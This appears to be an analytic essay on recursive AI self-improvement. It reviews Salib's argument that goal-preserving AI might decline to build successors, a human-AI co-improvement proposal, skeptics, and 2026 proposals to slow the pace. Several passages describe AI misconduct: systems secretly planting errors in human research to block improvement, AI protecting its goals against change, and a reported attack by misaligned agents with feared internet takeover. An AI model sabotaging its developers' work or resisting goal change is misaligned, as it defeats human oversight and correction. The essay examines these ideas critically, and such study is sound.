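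Small doubts about each of six premises can add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion has a 26% chance. That rises to 74% if each premise has a 95% chance, and falls below 2% if each has a 50% chance. These figures are only illustrations, and a low result would not mean that AI is safe. Salib points out that people could build a dangerous system without self-improvement, or use a weaker one to make weapons.

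### Why a capable system might decline

Salib accepts the usual reasons for fearing misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from those its makers intended, and uses them to argue against the second premise. If people can't be sure a more capable system will share their goals, a system that builds its own successor can't be sure either. A system that protects its goals would then have a reason not to improve itself. He uses words such as "want" and "fear" as shorthand for how such a system would act, without assuming it has feelings.

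Copying the objective may not solve the problem. Suppose a system earns reward only for paper clips it makes itself. If it gives its successor the same objective, the successor earns reward only for its own paper clips, and the two compete for steel.

Suppose instead that both systems have the same objective, making paper clips. The first may have learned in training to value bending metal, because bending earned the reward. Its successor may discover that casting is more efficient and come to value casting. The successor would then make more paper clips but fail by the first system's learned goal. In a shorter version of the paper, Salib adds that a successor whose goals had changed would not want to change back.

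Salib then asks in what order AI systems would gain three abilities: recognizing this risk, improving AI, and aligning a successor (making it pursue the intended goals). Most people can understand the risk, few can improve the most advanced AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore expects systems to recognize the risk first and solve alignment last, and predicts that progress will pause at roughly human level, at least if the systems can influence it. If alignment came before self-improvement, a system would have no reason to avoid improving itself. But alignment would then have to be easier than improving AI, and people would probably solve it soon too.

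In Rozenshtein, Salib and Patja's podcast *Peter Salib on AI Self-Improvement* (2024), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein objects that a self-improving system has no separate successor to distrust. Salib replies that further training can change a system's goals just as training a new system can. This answer is good for retraining but weaker for a new scaffold around an unchanged language model, or for a faster routine with provably identical outputs.

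The argument also depends on how much the system could gain by building a successor. Suppose the system can achieve 1 unit of its goal as it is, while a successor would achieve 10 units if it shared the goal and nothing otherwise. Building the successor is then worthwhile if the chance of a shared goal is above 10%. The threshold is lower if people plan to switch the old system off anyway, because it gains less by waiting. Salib's conclusion therefore requires the uncertainty about the successor to be large compared with the possible gain. It also requires the system to be realistic in Everitt's sense, since the other two kinds of agent would not weigh the loss of their present goal correctly.

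Salib concedes that laboratories are deliberately building systems to improve AI, so self-improvement can happen without a system choosing it. This is the most damaging concession to his argument. He suggests that systems might cooperate to prevent such improvement, for instance by planting errors in human research. That might delay superintelligence, but a system that secretly sabotages its developers' work is already out of their control.

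### Improving people and AI together

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Meta, December 2025), Weston and Foerster propose building AI that is good at doing research with people, and measuring that skill with new benchmarks. People and AI would choose problems, design experiments and analyse errors together. Weston and Foerster expect this to be faster than full automation, because current systems can't yet do all the research alone and have different strengths from people. They also expect it to be safer, because people could correct the direction of the research at every step, whereas an autonomous system might work towards a definition of success that leaves out human needs.

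Both claims are plausible as long as people contribute something that the AI can't. The paper has no experiment comparing the speed or safety of joint and automated research. Weston and Foerster also expect AI to outpace people in more and more areas, which would make the claim about speed weaker over time. Suppose the AI's part of a research cycle takes one day and the human part takes four. If the AI could do the human part equally well and instantly, a laboratory that removed the people would work five times as fast as one that kept them. A laboratory might still keep people for safety, but its research would then be slower, and competitors would be tempted to do without that safeguard. Weston and Foerster expect success to produce a system that can improve itself, so their proposal is mainly about how to reach that point.

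### Doubts about the first premise

Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, calls the idea that AI will start generating better and better AI by itself "nonsense" in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*. He points out that software has improved through feedback for decades. To improve recursively, in his view, a system would also have to improve its own training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world.

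The experiments so far don't contradict Bentley. Live Science describes one in which an AI system tested training techniques on a language model with 30 billion parameters, adjusting its approach after each round, and achieved a modest improvement after four rounds. But Bentley's conditions apply to a machine that works alone. In a laboratory, people can supply the chips and run the tests while AI does a growing share of the rest. His objection is stronger when applied to speed, because hardware and real-world tests take time.

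Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, says in the same article that she expects responsibility to pass to AI gradually, so there may never be an obvious last model built by people. If she is right, people can't count on a clear moment to stop and reconsider.

### Slowing the process down

In September 2026, Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly. One reason was the Hugging Face attack, which he said had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet, though this forecast is his own judgement. His other reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. This is harder to confirm than the attack, because Anthropic had not measured a sustained doubling in its own pace.

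Amodei's plan has three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI development, and governments would seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now believes an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

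Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further in November and proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that the law might require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one. Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*.

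If a gain again grows by a factor of 1.5 in each six-month round, it grows by a factor of 2.25 per year. Waiting an extra 14 days per round lowers the yearly factor to about 2.1, and waiting an extra 90 days lowers it to about 1.7. The gain still compounds, because waiting lengthens each round without changing the factor of 1.5. The case for waiting therefore depends on what people do with the time.

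According to the newsletter Noahpinion, a July 2026 public letter supporting pacing implicitly made three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would pose serious risks, and building the option to slow down is a good way to address those risks. Someone can accept the second claim but doubt the first and third.

Critics have attacked the third from both directions. US Representative Greg Casar thinks slowing down is not enough and wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". Alberto recounts opposition from the other direction in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Sam Altman of OpenAI and other industry leaders supported the September proposal, but President Trump rejected it and China's *Global Times* called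 it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that when Amodei called for everyone to slow down, Amodei's company was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.
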